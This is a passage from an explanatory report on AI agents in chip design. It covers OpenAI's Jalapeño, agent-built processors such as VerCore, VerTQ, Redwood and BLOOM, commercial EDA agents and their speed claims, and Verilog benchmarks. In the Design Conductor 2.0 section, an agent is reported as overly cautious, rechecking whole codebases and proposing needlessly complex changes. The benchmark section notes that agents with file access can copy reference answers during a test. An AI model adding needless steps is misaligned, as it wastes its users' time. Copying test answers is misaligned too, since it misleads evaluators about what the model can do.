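The nine months don't include the architecture work, which had begun by late 2024, according to ServeTheHome. Engineers began writing RTL in February 2025 and sent the design to be manufactured in November, according to Tom's Hardware. The first chips came back in May 2026, and SemiAnalysis expects most of the volume production towards the end of 2027.

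The size of the speedup depends on which step the count starts from. Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, didn't say where his old norm of 18 months to two years starts. Nine months would cut that norm by at least half, while sixteen months would cut it by 11% to 33%, a reduction a good team might manage without AI.

SemiAnalysis takes the schedule as evidence that AI speeds up chip design, but it also credits a very able team, a lot of money and pragmatic design decisions. Ho himself credits "a very talented team with the help of AI". He had worked on Google's TPUs, and his group at OpenAI grew from 20 to 40 people in the months before early 2025, according to a Reuters report quoted in thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Openai in house chip development*.

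Broadcom's contribution could also explain part of the speed. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* says that Broadcom reuses a lot of its logic across the chips it makes for different customers, which lets it deliver new ones faster than other companies. Ho later said that most of the RTL for the main computing die was new and that only some interface blocks were reused, so wholesale reuse is unlikely. The remaining explanation is Broadcom's experience in physical design, which OpenAI's announcement lists among the reasons for the speed. Broadcom's engineers had done that work many times, while OpenAI's team was making its first chip.

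Some design choices probably saved time as well. Engineers wrote more than half of the core in XLS rather than directly in Verilog, which would have shortened the work even if people had typed every line. The chip also repeats the same slice 64 times, so a team can put most of its effort into designing one slice and then copy it. OpenAI was also its own customer, so its chip designers could ask the people running ChatGPT what they needed, and they kept making major changes up to the day the RTL was frozen.

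For most of those nine months, OpenAI also had far weaker AI than it has now. The project began with models such as o3, and Infobae reports that only the forerunners of GPT-6 Astra, used towards the end, could work directly with Verilog and came close to running some design tools on their own. Ho says the models improved enormously during the project. The schedule is therefore poor evidence of what current models can do. The second-generation chip, which OpenAI says is approaching tape-out, may show more.

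AI shortened some steps. If Brockman is right about the month, engineers saved weeks on each round of optimisation, and faster rounds let them keep improving circuits later into the schedule. Nobody can say how much of the total this accounts for unless a similar team builds a similar chip without AI. Ho expects future projects to go faster than they would without AI models, but he wouldn't promise nine months again.

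### Parts that have reached the AI period

Parallel adders are the strongest case for AI taking over the design of a chip part. A chip company with another $1,000 to spend on finding a better 64-bit adder would probably gain more from further AI search than from paying an engineer to rearrange carries by hand. But the evidence is indirect, because Nvidia compared its adders with those from commercial software, not with the work of engineers who could use both the AI and the software.

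The multipliers and dot-product blocks in Jalapeño may be close to meeting the test. OpenAI's models improved on human versions of all of them, and the circuits work in silicon. But OpenAI hasn't published any experiment on whether the models would have done as well without its engineers, who were involved throughout, choosing which blocks to work on and checking the results. Floorplanning is further from meeting the test, because researchers still disagree about whether AlphaChip beats a method from the 1980s.

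The adders and multipliers have an exact specification, a tool can check each new version against the old one, and scoring is quick. A program can therefore try thousands of versions and easily discard the bad ones. But someone must first decide that the chip needs a BF16 multiplier, how many to include, and whether each should take one clock cycle or two. That last choice depends on the neighbouring circuits. If the next stage can't accept a result any earlier, a faster multiplier doesn't help, and the version with the best score may be wrong for the chip.

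Architects have no finished design to check a new one against. OpenAI has a simulator that predicts Jalapeño's performance to within 5% of the real hardware, according to SemiAnalysis, so a program could in principle score different architectures in much the same way. But someone would still have to choose the workloads to score them on. Running a language model involves several phases that need different amounts of computing and memory, and the mix changes as models and their uses change. OpenAI's architects considered building a separate chip for each phase, but chose one balanced chip because they couldn't predict how many of each they would need. Whether that was right depends on the models OpenAI runs in 2028, which its engineers can't test today, even with the simulator.

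## AI agents that design a whole chip from a written specification

OpenAI's engineers chose which Jalapeño circuits to improve and gave the models working versions to start from. Other groups have given AI agents a written description of a chip and had them design the rest. These projects better test whether AI could take over chip design, because the agents must make decisions that affect the whole chip. The agents have produced working designs within days or weeks. But most of the designs are small, nobody has yet measured a manufactured chip made from one of the 2026 designs, and experienced engineers set the agents' goals.

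### A processor learned from examples

Cheng, Jin and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had earlier generated a processor core without a written specification, using only examples of inputs and the correct outputs (*Pushing the Limits of Machine Design*, 2023). Their program treats each output bit as an unknown function of the input bits. It guesses that the function is always 0 or always 1 and checks the guess against random examples. If any example contradicts the guess, it picks one input bit and makes separate guesses for when that bit is 0 and when it is 1.

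An OR gate, which outputs 1 if either of its two inputs is 1, shows how this works. No constant fits all the examples, so the program splits on the first input. When that input is 1, every example outputs 1, so the program uses the constant 1. When it is 0, the outputs still vary, so the program splits again on the second input, and the output then matches that input. The processor had 1,798 input bits and 1,826 output bits, so the researchers also had to merge branches that behaved alike to keep the tree manageable.

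The program finished in under five hours, and the researchers estimated that people would have needed about 5,000 hours for an equivalent design. They had the chip manufactured, and it ran Linux at 300 MHz, about as fast as Intel's 80486SX from 1991. The claim in Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet* that no AI-designed chip exists in silicon is therefore wrong. But the method needs a large supply of correct answers, so in practice a processor or simulator with the same behaviour must already exist. The method does not help engineers decide what a new chip should do.

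### Verkor's first processor

Language models can start a chip design from a written specification. Verkor ran its agent system, Design Conductor, in December 2025 and published the results in March 2026. The 219-word specification asked for a simple processor, VerCore, that would run programs written for RISC-V, an open instruction set. It set the clock rate, the limit on cycles per instruction, the number of pipeline stages, the way to store registers, how late in each clock cycle signals could arrive, and the layout software. The goal was the highest possible score on CoreMark, a small standard benchmark. Verkor also supplied the RISC-V manuals, a compiler and Spike, which simulates a correct RISC-V processor.

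A processor with a five-stage pipeline fetches each instruction, decodes it, does the arithmetic, accesses memory and writes the result to a register. It can work on five instructions at once, one in each stage, which saves time but causes conflicts. An instruction may need a result that the one ahead of it hasn't written yet, and a jump makes the instructions fetched just after it useless.

The agent first wrote a design proposal describing each stage and how it would handle such conflicts. One solution was forwarding, which sends a result straight to the instruction that needs it without waiting for it to be written to a register. A second agent then reviewed the plans. For the multiplier, it worked through seven cases clock cycle by clock cycle, including a multiplication followed immediately by an addition that needs the product. It found two major concerns and three minor ones, but no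 critical problems.

Next, the agent wrote the RTL one module at a time, with a test program for each, and revised each module until it passed. It then joined the modules and ran whole programs on both VerCore and Spike, comparing what each wrote to registers and memory. The programs included CoreMark and MD5, a checksum calculation.

### How the agent traced a bug

The faulty jump described earlier turned up during these comparisons. The third register write should have put 0x3224 into register x2, as it did in Spike, but VerCore put 0x300c into register x5. (The prefix 0x marks a number in base 16.) The agent converted the simulator's recording of 403 signals into a table and searched it with Python.

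It then looked up the instructions in the test program. The instruction at address 0x2008 was a jump to 0x2020. The next instruction, at 0x200c, adds a constant to its own address and stores the sum in x5. The stray value fits this instruction, because 0x200c plus 0x1000 is 0x300c.

To find out why the instruction had run, the agent traced the jump through the pipeline. The signal that marks a jump as taken had switched on correctly, so the processor had recognised the jump. One clock cycle later the instruction from 0x200c was in the arithmetic stage, and two cycles after that its result reached x5. So the fault was in the flush logic, which should have cancelled that instruction. The agent's routine at this point was to propose a fix, change the RTL and run the tests again.

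An engineer would probably have found the bug in much the same way. Spike made the search easy by identifying the first wrong value, which left only a few clock cycles to examine. A new kind of chip has no reference like Spike, so someone has to build one before an agent can use it.

### Timing, layout and results

Once the tests passed, the agent worked on speed. At 1.6 GHz a clock cycle lasts 625 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), and signals have to get through each chain of gates between two storage elements within that time. The slowest chain, called the critical path, limits the clock speed of the whole processor. The agent read the tools' timing reports and rewrote the RTL to shorten slow paths. It built a multiplier with four balanced stages that could run at 2.57 GHz on its own.

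Some decisions involved a trade-off. A processor that resolves branches early wastes one cycle on each taken branch instead of two, but its critical path is longer. The agent built both versions, took each through to a layout, and chose the one-cycle version.

Krishna and colleagues stopped the run after a set number of tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. In 12 hours, the agent produced several complete layouts, each 70 micrometres on a side. The best ran at 1.48 GHz, 7.5% below the target, and scored 3,261 on the CoreMark benchmark. Verkor compares this with the Celeron SU2300, an Intel laptop chip it dates to 2011.

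That comparison favours VerCore. The clock rate comes from ASAP7, an academic model of a 7-nanometre process that no factory uses, and nobody has manufactured VerCore. CoreMark also makes few demands on memory, which helps VerCore's score because the processor has no caches of its own.

RISC-V cores designed by people are a better standard for judging VerCore, which scores 2.20 CoreMark points per megahertz. VexRiscv, an open-source core designed by people, scores 2.57, according to published figures collected in *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, 2026) for comparison with that paper's own processor. VerCore therefore does about 14% less work per clock cycle than VexRiscv, though differences in compilers and memory could account for some of the gap.

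### Why the specification mattered so much

Krishna and colleagues describe the agent's mistakes. Its first attempts at forwarding often created very long critical paths, which it noticed only when it saw the timing results. When one version was too slow, it began a major redesign with a deeper pipeline before looking for simpler explanations. It also sometimes treated Verilog as a list of steps, although the lines describe circuits that all operate at once, and it once concluded that fewer dependent lines of code would make the circuit faster. The agent eventually corrected these errors using the timing reports, but this used extra time and tokens.

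The requirements also had to be precise and measurable. When Krishna and colleagues left out the limit of 1.5 cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a processor that was much worse at branches and forwarding. With the limit, the agent added a cycle counter to its tests and checked that the processor met the target. A one-line requirement from someone who knew what tends to go wrong therefore made a large difference to the design, as one would expect in the Cyborg period.

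Krishna and colleagues conclude that experienced architects will still be essential. Tom's Hardware reports their estimate that a production-ready chip would still need five to ten experts, and adds that the computing needed grows faster than the design's complexity. Krishna and colleagues still predict that teams with such systems will tape out the most complex chips in three to six months. Their main evidence is that the agent could fix faults in the code of a much larger processor with a 13-stage pipeline. Repairing a large processor is easier than designing one, so the prediction is mostly a guess, and it comes from a company that sells the system.

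### Design Conductor 2.0

In May 2026 Verkor published four designs from a rebuilt system that used models released in April. The largest was VerTQ, the small accelerator for language models mentioned earlier. A language model stores intermediate results for all the text it has processed so far, and in a long conversation these take up a lot of memory. VerTQ compresses them by a factor of 4.3, using a hardware version of a Google algorithm called TurboQuant, and calculates attention without decompressing them first.

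The agent received the TurboQuant paper, a software version of the algorithm and about a page of instructions. It worked for roughly 80 hours and produced a design with 5,129 arithmetic units, laid out for an FPGA at the 125 MHz clock rate given in the instructions. Krishna and colleagues estimate that the circuit would occupy 5.7 square millimetres if TSMC made it on a 16-nanometre process.

Verification was harder than for VerCore because there was no exact right answer. The agent used 16-bit numbers where it could, so VerTQ's results differed slightly from those of the reference software. Each difference might be harmless rounding or a real fault, and the agent had to trace them one by one. Most were harmless, but one came from a circuit that approximates exponentials with a polynomial, which was too crude for some inputs. The agent replaced it with a fifth-degree polynomial:

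e^x ≈ 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + x⁴/24 + x⁵/120

At x = −1 this gives 0.3667, close to the true value of 0.3679. Stopping at the x³ term would give 0.3333.

The agent also simulated VerTQ with all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, but on only 64 tokens of text, because Verkor had too few servers for longer runs. Compression is most useful with many thousands of tokens, so the simulation did not test VerTQ under the conditions it is meant for.

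The best result compared with human work was on a much smaller circuit, a 32-bit floating-point adder. The users first asked for 500 MHz and later, on a different FPGA, for 800 MHz. The agent reached 896 MHz, partly by trying many settings of the layout software. Krishna and colleagues say this is faster than the FPGA maker's own library adder, which has a similar number of stages and uses slightly less logic. The agent tested its adder on 918,000 pairs of numbers, a tiny fraction of the 2^64 possible pairs.

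The other two designs show that "autonomous" can cover very different amounts of help. One was an encryption circuit. The agent used one structure for an FPGA and another for a 7-nanometre chip. The users had told it that the FPGA structure would be too slow on the chip and that it should divide the work into many short stages, although Krishna and colleagues present the change as the agent's choice. The other design added a function to an existing network switch, and its instructions specified the buffers, the counters and the order in which units should take turns.

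### Token use, review and training data

VerTQ took 6.7 times as long as VerCore and used 12 times as much computing, measured by token cost. The adder used 2.1 times as much computing as VerCore, mostly because of the testing, even though VerCore is an entire processor. Krishna and colleagues don't publish the costs in dollars. Tom's Hardware says VerCore took "many tens of billions of tokens", but Krishna and colleagues use that phrase for the amount such a system must be able to handle, not for a measured total. Without prices, nobody can apply the budget test and compare another hour of an engineer's time with another run of the agent.

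The new system was more capable but often too cautious. When asked how many floating-point units a design contained, it sometimes rechecked the whole codebase and took 20 minutes to answer. It also proposed complicated RTL changes when a small edit to a layout script would have worked, and it sometimes chose target clock rates that were too high. Krishna and colleagues found that human review had become the main bottleneck. The only remedy they found was to have designers think through the main constraints before the agent starts, which moves some of the expert work from the end of the project to the beginning.

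Some people in the industry had objected to the first paper because open-source RISC-V processors were probably in the models' training data. Krishna and colleagues call this objection "specious", but it deserves more consideration. They reported that VerCore had rediscovered the critical path of the original MIPS processor, a classic five-stage design, but a model that had read descriptions of that processor would likely produce the same thing.

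VerTQ is a better answer, because Krishna and colleagues knew of no existing hardware for TurboQuant, so the agent couldn't have copied the whole design. It could still have drawn on the many published designs for parts such as multipliers and attention circuits. Engineers also learn from published designs, and a customer wouldn't mind if the agent reused a good adder from memory. The objection matters more for forecasting, since success with familiar parts is weak evidence about chips that need new ones. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a survey, calls Design Conductor 2.0 the most direct example of an agent designing AI hardware, but notes that such methods have rarely been tested on AI accelerators.

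### Redwood

Architect Labs claims more autonomy than Verkor does, and for a larger system. *Redwood* (2026), the company's paper, reports that two architects wrote a high-level specification and AI produced everything below it in under two weeks, including the RTL, the tests, formal proofs, and the chip's low-level software. When the architects changed the specification, the AI checked the new design and had it running on hardware within 48 hours.

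The hardware is an FPGA running at 250 MHz. It can run language models with several billion parameters, which is good evidence that the main calculations work, since a serious arithmetic fault would probably turn the output into nonsense. Rarer faults are harder to rule out. Architect Labs says every block reached 95% coverage, meaning that the tests exercised 95% of the items on a list, such as lines of code or combinations of signals. Faults could remain in the untested items. AI wrote both the design and the tests, so the same misreading of the specification could have affected both.

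*Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the company used measurements from the FPGA to estimate how Redwood would perform if Samsung made it on an 8-nanometre process. It then compared the estimate with measurements of a real Jetson, a small Nvidia computer for robots and other devices. Redwood was an estimated 1.75 times as fast and used about 47% less power. These figures imply about 3.3 times as much work per watt, though the company gives 3.4.

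Such estimates can be wrong, because an FPGA and a manufactured chip have different wires, memories and power losses. Nvidia also announced a successor to its current model in the same week. It is due in the first half of 2027, and Nvidia says it will double the current model's performance. Architect Labs calls Redwood "production-worthy", but it can't establish that until a factory has made the chip.

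### One person and a proof checker

Jason Hickey, a former Caltech professor who had designed network chips in the 1980s, tried to make AI agents' work trustworthy by having them prove it correct. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes five weeks in which he directed five agents through ordinary consumer subscriptions. They spent most of that time on pure mathematics. In the last seven days the agents built a compiler, a small operating program and a chip with a RISC-V processor, and Hickey wrote none of the RTL.

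The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks each step of a proof and rejects the proof if any step is faulty. Hickey therefore didn't have to read the proofs, but he did have to read the statements they proved, because a correct proof of the wrong statement is useless. Other software compared successive versions of the circuit by searching for an input that would make them behave differently.

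The proofs cover only part of the chip. The version that Hickey first submitted for manufacture had 902 flip-flops, which each store one bit. Software generated 288 of them, mostly in units that multiply and add, from descriptions that the kernel had checked. The agents wrote the RTL for the other 614, including those in the processor core. The comparison software can check whether synthesis preserved the meaning of that RTL, but not whether the RTL is what Hickey wanted.

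Hickey also measured his own time, but only for the last 4.86 days, when he was engaged for 37 hours and 21 minutes, or nearly eight hours a day. Over the whole project, he held 20 meetings with the agents to settle major decisions, and he vetoed one design. He says his results don't show what other people could do with the same method.

He submitted the chip to Tiny Tapeout, a service that puts many small designs on one wafer so that hobbyists and researchers can afford to have them made. The submission period closed on September 7, 2026, and he expects the chips around May 12, 2027. Until then, the project shows that one expert with AI can get a modest design accepted for manufacture, but not that the chip works.

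### Comparisons with processors designed by people

In October 2026 Itoh and Kadomoto, of the University of Tokyo, reported a processor that does more work per clock cycle than well-known open-source ones. A person set the goals, suggested directions such as running several instructions at once, approved the work and decided when to stop. AI agents did the detailed design, wrote the RTL and tested it on an FPGA board. According to the records for three of the later improvements, the person sent 11 messages to the coordinating agent, while the other agents ran 115 simulations and produced 29 candidate designs.

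The processor began at 1.36 CoreMark points per megahertz and ended at 5.61. The largest gain, from 3.32 to 5.44, came when it began to handle up to three instructions at a time and run them out of order, starting whichever were ready. The person had suggested out-of-order execution, among other directions. It is a standard technique, so an agent might have proposed it too, but the study didn't test that.

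NaxRiscv, a comparable processor designed by people, scores 5.02 points per megahertz, about 11% less. But it runs at 155 MHz, compared with 130 MHz for the Tokyo processor, so its total score is about 6% higher. It also uses less than half as much of the FPGA's logic. The researchers used a slower grade of FPGA than the one used for the published NaxRiscv figures, so the clock rates are hard to compare. The two designs look roughly competitive.

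In one case from the study, an agent relying on a short test would have kept a worse design. A modified version of the processor used fewer cycles than its predecessor over 10 rounds of CoreMark but almost 10% more over 8,000, because it became permanently slower at round 238. A circuit that predicts when to delay a memory read had stored a setting that made the read wait every time, so the circuit could never detect that the wait was unnecessary. The FPGA revealed the slowdown in minutes, whereas a full simulation took almost four hours.

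A month later, *From Seed to BLOOM* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger gain, but its agents improved an existing processor instead of starting from a specification. The processor was BOOM, an open-source design that people at Berkeley had developed for more than a decade. In less than a month of running time, the agents increased the work it did per clock cycle by 85% and its clock rate by 27%, which together made it 2.34 times as fast on a standard set of demanding programs. The new version, BLOOM, took up 33% more area.

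Those figures use an old 130-nanometre process whose details are public. Cui and colleagues also synthesised BLOOM for a commercial 16-nanometre process, whose secret details they weren't allowed to show the agents. On that process, BLOOM's critical path was about 14% longer than BOOM's. If the 85% gain per cycle still held, BLOOM would be about 1.6 times as fast as BOOM. That would still be a large improvement over a mature academic design, but they didn't compare BLOOM directly with the best commercial processors.

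People didn't intervene in individual designs, but they spent months developing the system and changed its goal partway through. At first the agents maximised work per clock cycle. Their best design did 74% more per cycle than BOOM, but its critical path was 2.5 times as long, so it would have run about 30% slower overall. People had to notice that this was the wrong goal, and after about 300 hours the researchers told the system to minimise running time instead. The later designs overtook BOOM.

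### How much people still contribute

None of these projects compared people alone, AI alone and a team of both on the same job with the same budget, so they don't show which period chip design is in. The limited evidence suggests the Cyborg period, because a line in Verkor's specification and a change of goal at Berkeley each made a large difference, and both came from people who understood processors.

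*Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (2025) reached a similar conclusion before the 2026 results came out. It recommends that an architect clear up gaps in the specification, help with difficult bugs, and approve or reject the agents' fixes. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said that designing a complete graphics processor from a prompt remained a distant goal, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*. Redwood and BLOOM, which appeared later, make that goal look closer, but a flagship graphics processor is far larger than either.

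The table compares the seven projects. "Tokyo processor" is Itoh and Kadomoto's, and "Hickey's chip" is the one he submitted to Tiny Tapeout.

| Project | Who wrote the specification | What else people did | What the checks covered | Manufactured? | Comparison with human designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 processor | Nobody; the program learned from correct inputs and outputs | Built the learning method and supplied the examples | Random examples, then Linux and benchmarks on the chip | Yes | About as fast as a 1991 Intel chip |
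| VerCore | Verkor's team, in 219 words | Supplied tools and a reference simulator; stopped the run | Each module, then whole programs against Spike | No | About 14% less work per cycle than VexRiscv |
| VerTQ | Verkor's team gave a page of instructions; the agent worked out the details | Supplied the algorithm and software; reviewed results | Modules, and a small language model with 64 tokens | No; laid out for an FPGA | No equivalent hardware known |
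| Redwood | Two architects | Revised the specification; nothing below it, says the company | 95% coverage, proofs, and language models on an FPGA | No; runs on an FPGA | 1.75 times as fast as an Nvidia Jetson, by projection |
| Hickey's chip | Hickey, working with the agents | Ruled on major decisions; submitted the design | Proofs for part of the chip; equivalence checks between versions | Submitted; chips expected in May 2027 | None published |
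| Tokyo processor | A researcher set goals in stages | Suggested directions, approved work, decided when to stop | A reference model, full simulation and board runs | No; runs on an FPGA | 12% more work per cycle than NaxRiscv, but a lower total score |
| BLOOM | Nobody; agents started from an existing processor | Built the system and changed its goal | Unit tests and 30 trillion instructions simulated on FPGAs | No | 2.34 times as fast as BOOM at 130 nm; roughly 1.6 times at 16 nm |

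## AI agents in commercial design software, and independent tests of them

Verkor and Architect Labs are start-ups that chose their own demonstration projects. Most chip engineers use software from Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens EDA. In 2026 all three companies introduced agents that operate this software, and they claim speedups of up to fifty times. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) found that every speedup figure came from a vendor or a vendor's customer, often qualified by "up to", and that the figures often measure different things against different baselines.

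### What the three companies offer

Cadence's ChipStack works mainly on verification, planning tests, running them and tracing failures back to the code. Cadence bought the Seattle start-up that created it in November 2025 and launched the product in February 2026. EMSNow's *Cadence Releases ChipStack AI Super Agent* names Altera, Nvidia, Qualcomm and Tenstorrent among the early users. In September Cadence (2026) added an agent that writes RTL from a specification and updates older RTL to meet new requirements. Cadence has separate agents for physical design and analogue circuits.

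Synopsys calls its agents AgentEngineer. In March it showed a group of them that turns a written specification into RTL, checks the code for common errors, writes tests and repeats the process until the design meets its targets. By late September the range had grown to seven agents, a few of them for other kinds of engineering. The Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* reports more than 50 customer engagements. It also describes an agreement, announced on September 30, for OpenAI and Synopsys to develop a model that operates Synopsys' tools directly. The companies gave no release date.

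Siemens' Fuse has a supervisor agent that plans a job and assigns parts of it to worker agents, which can use tools from Siemens or other companies. Siemens (2026) advertises audit trails and points where a person must approve the work, but its launch announcement contains no speed figures. A related Siemens toolkit has five agents for writing and checking RTL, and engineers can run them from general coding assistants such as Claude Code.

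Some of these products are not yet on sale. Cadence (2026) expected to give early-access customers its most autonomous version of ChipStack in the second half of 2026, and Synopsys plans to make its seven agents available late in the year. *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* (Burke, 2026) reports that all three companies build their agents on Nvidia's AI software. Nvidia also uses Cadence's and Siemens' products to design its own chips, so its praise for those two companies comes from a supplier as well as a customer.

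### How the agents work

All three products use a loop in which a language model proposes a change and an older program, which always gives the same answer for the same input, accepts or rejects it.

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to test a buffer, a small memory that holds up to eight items on their way from one circuit to another. The agent reads the specification and writes some tests, which a simulator runs. The simulator's report shows that no test covered adding an item to a full buffer. The agent writes a test for that case, and when the simulator runs it, the buffer loses an item. The agent searches the recorded signals, finds that the RTL detects a full buffer one clock cycle too late, and proposes a correction. The simulator then reruns every test. If any fail, the agent tries another correction. If they all pass, it moves on to the next untested case.

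Chip companies automated the running of tests long before they had language models, but when a test failed, an engineer usually had to work out why and decide what to do next. AI agents now make many of those decisions and can pursue several possibilities at once. Cadence's agents rely on its Xcelium simulator and Jasper proof software to check their work, and these tools usually catch a model's confident mistakes.

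As with Redwood, simulation can't reveal a misreading that affects both the RTL and the tests. If the specification leaves out whether a full buffer should reject a new item or overwrite the oldest one, the design will pass simulation whichever the agent guessed. This is one reason to keep people involved. Anand Thiruvengadam, an executive at Synopsys, told Tom's Hardware that people would still make the crucial approvals.

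### Levels of autonomy

Cadence and Synopsys each wrote their own scale, from Level 1 to Level 5, for rating their agents. Siemens doesn't use numbered levels. Carmakers rate self-driving cars in a similar way, but they share one published standard.

Cadence's scale runs from AI that optimises settings, through chatbots, complex reasoning and agentic workflows, to full autonomy, which means taking a design from specification to verification "with minimal human intervention". On Synopsys' scale, as I-Connect007 reports it, Level 2 is a single agent doing one step, Level 3 is several agents handling complex actions, Level 4 is a workflow that adapts as it learns, and Level 5 is autonomous decision-making. Several agents working together would therefore be Level 3 for Synopsys but probably Level 4 for Cadence. Neither scale specifies how large the design must be, how often a person may step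 in or how many faults may remain.

Cadence announced in June, without qualification, that ChipStack "now operates at Level-5 autonomy". Rob Knoth, a senior director at Cadence, more cautiously told Tom's Hardware that the demonstration was "bounded Level 5 in one domain" and put most of the company's agents at an advanced Level 4. Synopsys claims Level 5 abilities for its newest agents but also insists that human engineers "will and must always be in the loop".

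Level 5 is therefore compatible with the Cyborg period, because neither scale measures how much an engineer's review still improves the chip.

### The claimed gains

The table gives the main speed claims and, where the companies stated it, what they compared their agents with. Library characterisation means calculating the speed and power of each gate that a factory can make.

| Who reported it | Claimed gain | Work measured | Compared with |
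|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | Over 40 times faster | One loop of RTL checking at Nvidia | A typical loop of five weeks |
| Altera, a Cadence customer | About 10 times less effort | Verification, "in some areas" | Not stated |
| Synopsys | 2 times, and up to 5 times in select cases | Specification to verified RTL | A team taking four to six months |
| Synopsys | Up to 50 times faster, with 20% more coverage | Time to validated RTL | Workflows without its agents |
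| Synopsys | 25% to 40% less time | Debugging, in early evaluations | Not stated |
| Fujitsu, a Synopsys customer | 10% to 30% higher productivity | Generating RTL code | Not stated |
| Siemens | More than 10 times faster | Library characterisation | Not stated |

Cadence's figure is internally consistent, since a fortieth of five weeks (840 hours) is 21 hours, just under a day. But the announcement describes what each Nvidia engineer "will" do with the agents, so the figure may be a forecast. Cadence doesn't say who measured the gain, or on how many designs.

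The claim of 2 to 5 times is more useful because it covers a longer stretch of work. Synopsys (2026) said in March that its agents were already helping customers double their productivity. On its product page, the company advertises "up to a 2X productivity boost", which would put doubling at the upper end of ordinary results. Doubled productivity could also mean that half as many engineers finish in the same time, which would cut the cost of a chip without getting it released any sooner.

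Synopsys explains the baseline for the claim of 50 times only in a footnote, as traditional verification without AgentEngineer, and doesn't give the size of the design or the number of engineers. The extra 20% of coverage is ambiguous too. If the tests had exercised 75% of the items on the list, a 20% improvement could mean 90% or 95%, and the last few points are usually the hardest to get. Synopsys's September announcement, *Synopsys Powers Autonomous Engineering with a Broad Portfolio of Long-Horizon Agents*, reprinted by Design & Reuse, lists the same figure among results "by market leaders", next to a "30% productivity boost", which is probably the top of Fujitsu's range of 10% to 30%.

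In July, Synopsys announced with AMD and Microsoft that its agents made debugging 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast. This claim is easier to believe because the speedup is modest, but AMD was still evaluating the agents at the time. Tom's Hardware notes that AMD, the only evaluator Synopsys named that month, has provided an endorsement but no analysis.

### Why 40 times and 2 times can both be true

A large gain on one loop can produce a much smaller gain on the whole job. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes

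1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

Suppose a team takes 20 weeks to get from a specification to verified RTL, and spends ten of them running tests and fixing failures. If agents make that part 40 times faster, it takes a quarter of a week. The team still needs the other ten weeks to settle the specification, write the code and review the results, so the whole job takes 10.25 weeks, which is 1.95 times as fast. Even if testing and fixing took no time, the team would finish only twice as fast. To finish five times as fast with the same agents, it would have to be spending more than 16 of its original 20 weeks on testing and fixing.

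The effect on a whole chip is even smaller. Saving 9.75 weeks shortens an 18-month project by about 12.5% if its stages run one after another. If engineers spend four of the 20 weeks writing RTL, Fujitsu's 30% productivity gain on that work would by itself save a little under one week.

Time saved is an incomplete measure, because engineers may use that time to run more tests and end up with a better chip on the same schedule. They may also lose some of it to reviewing more output, as Verkor's engineers did. The companies claim less for physical design, where a single tool run can take days. In its July announcement, Synopsys says only that its agents' first results were better, and gives no number.

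### Public benchmarks

Researchers outside the EDA companies test AI on fixed sets of design problems. Usually, the model writes RTL from a description of a circuit, and a simulator compares the circuit's behaviour with that of a reference design. *Benchmarking LLMs for Verilog Design Flows*, *RTL-BenchLS* and several other 2026 papers criticise how these tests work.

The most obvious weakness of the benchmarks is that their designs are small. *LLM-enabled Behavior Driven Development Workflow for Formally Verified Hardware Designs* (2026) compares four popular benchmarks. The largest of the four, VerilogEval v2, has 156 problems, each asking for a single module, a self-contained piece of a circuit. RTLLM 2.0 has 50 problems of the same kind. CVDP, published in 2025, also has tasks for agents. ChipBench, from January 2026, is closer to real work because some of its 45 designs consist of several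 connected modules. A commercial chip is far larger than any of these designs, and many of the difficulties in designing one come from fitting thousands of modules together.

Benchmarks stay small because each problem needs a specification, matching RTL and tests, all written by hand, as *RTL-BenchLS* (2026) explains. *RTL-BenchLS* includes more than 10,000 verified designs by using tasks whose answers come from the existing code. The larger set makes the results less sensitive to a few odd problems, but the tasks are less like what an engineer does with a new specification.

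Researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@5 of 67%. The higher figure is useful only to someone who can identify a correct attempt among the five. The benchmark has a reference design to check them against, but an engineer working on a new circuit usually doesn't.

*Benchmarking LLMs for Verilog Design Flows* (2026) argues that many published scores don't show whether anyone could build the circuit. It tested the output of open-source models by searching for suspicious code, running simulations, and synthesizing the designs into logic gates. The models did badly on state machines, which are circuits whose response depends on what happened earlier, such as a traffic-light controller. TinyLlama, with only 1.1 billion parameters, produced valid syntax most often and came close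 to the larger Llama-3-8B in simulation. According to the paper, this suggests that a good workflow can matter as much as a large model. However, these models are far weaker than the best ones of 2026, and code with valid syntax can still describe a useless circuit, such as an adder that always outputs zero.

A circuit can pass a test of its behaviour and still be too big or use too much power. In early evaluations, RTL from Cadence's newest agent took up 24% less area and used 18% less power, on average, than code from a general-purpose model working without Cadence's tools. Cadence compared its agent with another AI, so the result doesn't show how either would do against an engineer.

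As with VerCore, models may have learned a published benchmark's answers in training. An agent with access to files can also find the answers during the test. *CHIA* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a research framework from Berkeley that runs the agent and the design tools in separate containers, so that the agent can't copy the reference design during the test. This doesn't remove anything the model learned in training.

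*CHIA* also includes a much harder test than the benchmarks. Agents changed the RTL of BOOM, the open-source processor from which the BLOOM project started. The modified processor ran a standard set of demanding programs to completion, more than 25 trillion instructions in all, and was faster while staying within limits on area and clock rate. Agents that can run tools and correct themselves may therefore be considerably better than scores on small, one-shot problems would indicate.

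AI agents seem to be weaker in physical design. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (June 2026) tested 11 leading models on 353 physical-design tasks and found a substantial gap between their understanding of the concepts and their ability to get results with the tools. It doesn't cover models released since then.

### Tests of the commercial agents

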